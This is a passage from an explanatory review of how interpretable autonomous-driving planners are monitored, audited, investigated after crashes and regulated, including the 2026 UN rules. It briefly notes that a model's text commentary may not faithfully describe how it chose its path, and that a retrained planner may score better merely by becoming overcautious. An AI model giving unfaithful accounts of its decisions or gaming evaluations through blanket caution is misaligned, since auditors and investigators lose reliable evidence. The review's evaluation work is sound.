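VAD's planning vector may still contain useful information despite these results. VAD calculates its path from this vector, the ego state and the command, so any information in the path about a coming failure must already be in those inputs. The path may be easier for a small monitor to learn from, while 512 additional numbers give the monitor more accidental patterns to fit. Advani and colleagues tested simple monitors on two networks, and all their tests of VAD were open-loop. A better monitor might extract more from the activations.

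Predicting a failure is also different from finding its cause. A monitor might learn that fast left turns often go wrong, and a car could slow down when warned. But an engineer needs to know whether the planner missed a cyclist, for example, and needs better perception, or detected the cyclist but planned to drive on anyway, and needs better planning. Both faults can produce the same path at the same speed, so a monitor that uses only the path and speed can't distinguish them. Activations might distinguish them, as they did for ReCogDrive, which improved greatly when researchers retrained only the part that produces the path.

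Advani and colleagues' comparison would also be useful for other warning signals. Yang and colleagues' attribution maps in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* predicted collisions about as well in new scenes as in the scenes used to fit the predictions. But the ego state and planned path would be a harder baseline to beat than the number and arrangement of objects.

### Testing coverage, investigating crashes and checking repairs

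Before a car goes on the road, an auditor has to judge whether its tests cover enough situations. Five road users with ten possible states each make 100,000 scenes. If a planner has a slot for each road user and handles the slots separately, the auditor can test the 50 individual states and then a sample of the combinations. But the auditor first has to show that the planner works this way. PlanT 2.0, for example, reacts to the overall arrangement of a scene, so testing one object at a time would miss some of its errors.

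A planner might instead rely on readable features that don't belong to any object, such as the length of free road ahead. The auditor can then check that vans, cyclists and fences all shorten the planner's estimate of that length, and look for obstacles that don't. This check would reveal little about whether the planner expects a cyclist to move differently from a fence.

If auditors cannot read a planner's features, they have to rely on testing it on a sample of scenes. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so a planner that passes every test probably has a failure rate below 3/n. Showing that it fails in fewer than one scene in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the result would apply only to the kinds of scene in the sample.

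Whatever kind of features the planner uses, the auditor should test it separately from its backup systems. The Motional car's planner produced paths that went through cyclists, but the backup systems stopped the car safely, which hid this serious fault. The concept layer drew attention to the fault, but checking the planner's own paths would have done so too.

After a crash with a cyclist, a timeline rebuilt from object slots would show when a slot first represented the cyclist, what label it had and where the planner predicted the cyclist would go. An investigator could then correct any error in the slot and rerun the planner to check whether the error had affected the plan. If the planner used a feature for the distance of free road ahead, the record might show that its estimate stayed at 40 metres until the last second. This would show that the planner had not registered the obstruction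 in time, but not whether it had failed to detect the cyclist or had predicted that they would move away.

If the features are unreadable, the investigator can still edit the scene and run the planner on it again. Brightening the image would test whether darkness contributed to the crash, and replacing the cyclist with a car would test whether the planner had a particular problem with cyclists. These tests could support a finding such as "the car would have braked in daylight", which may be enough to decide what to fix or who is responsible, but they can't show which part of the network went wrong.

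Engineers who repair a planner also have to show that they have fixed the fault and not just taught the planner to handle one scene. With slots, they can check separately whether the planner now detects cyclists and whether its path responds to them. With readable features, they have to check again that each feature's name is accurate, because retraining can change what the feature responds to. With unreadable features, they can only test the planner's behaviour in new scenes. Those scenes should include some where braking would be wrong, because a planner can avoid more crashes simply by becoming more cautious. This may have happened to GTRS when researchers ablated three uninterpretable features.

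### What developers keep readable

Several developers keep some readable output even when they train most of a system together. Waymo does this so that separate software can check its plans. Such checks often need a list of objects, whatever the planner uses internally. For example, Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Yu and colleagues describe as a set of formal constraints on safe motion, uses the distances and speeds of other road users.

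NVIDIA's Alpamayo and Wayve's LINGO-2 can both output a commentary as well as a path. Besides safety checks and explanations, *Alpamayo-R1* gives extra training signals as a reason to produce text. The text can provide those signals even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model chose its path.

Motional's researchers, who worked on the concept layer with Kenny, wanted it to help safety drivers anticipate mistakes and engineers find them. In an online study of 120 people, those who saw the concepts agreed much less with the safety driver's mistaken explanations than those who saw a generic message. Adding the layer changed the planner's driving scores in simulation by less than 1 per cent, so making a planner more readable doesn't have to make it drive worse. But this planner took a list of objects as input, and the result might not hold for one that takes camera images.

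A planner's path may not depend on its readable outputs. UniAD and VAD planned paths into stationary vehicles that they had usually detected, so their lists of detections would have explained those paths poorly.

### What the rules require

The United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). There are two sets of rules, according to the motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). The UN Regulation is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, while countries with different systems, such as the United States, can adopt the Global Technical Regulation into their own law. Having two sets may explain why UN News (2026) expected the rules to take effect within about a month, while The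 Straits Times gives January 2027.

The Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring and reporting on them after deployment, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They must also present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. UN News reports that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. A GlobalAutoRegs record of the March 2026 negotiations notes that both drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

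None of these requirements depends on whether a planner represents road users separately or in a form that people can read, so a manufacturer could in principle meet them with evidence about behaviour and safety management. But a safety case also has to justify confidence in situations that nobody has tested. A manufacturer would have a stronger argument about those situations if, in addition to test results, it could show how its planner represents cyclists and that the planner's paths depend on this representation.

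The following UK, EU and US provisions similarly deal with how cars behave, how companies manage risk and what they report, not with what a network's activations represent. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. The EU's 2022 type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles combine driving tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and in 2021 the federal road safety agency ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

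The data storage requirement could matter most for looking inside a planner. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) and UN News both report that vehicles need a data storage system for automated driving, and UN News adds that it must record safety-relevant data. Storing the activations of a model as large as Alpamayo 1 would be impractical, but investigators can recompute them from the camera images, the car's motion, the route command, the random noise and the exact version of the software. If the recorder keeps only speed, steering and braking, investigators won't be able to recompute the activations, or edit the scene and run the planner again.
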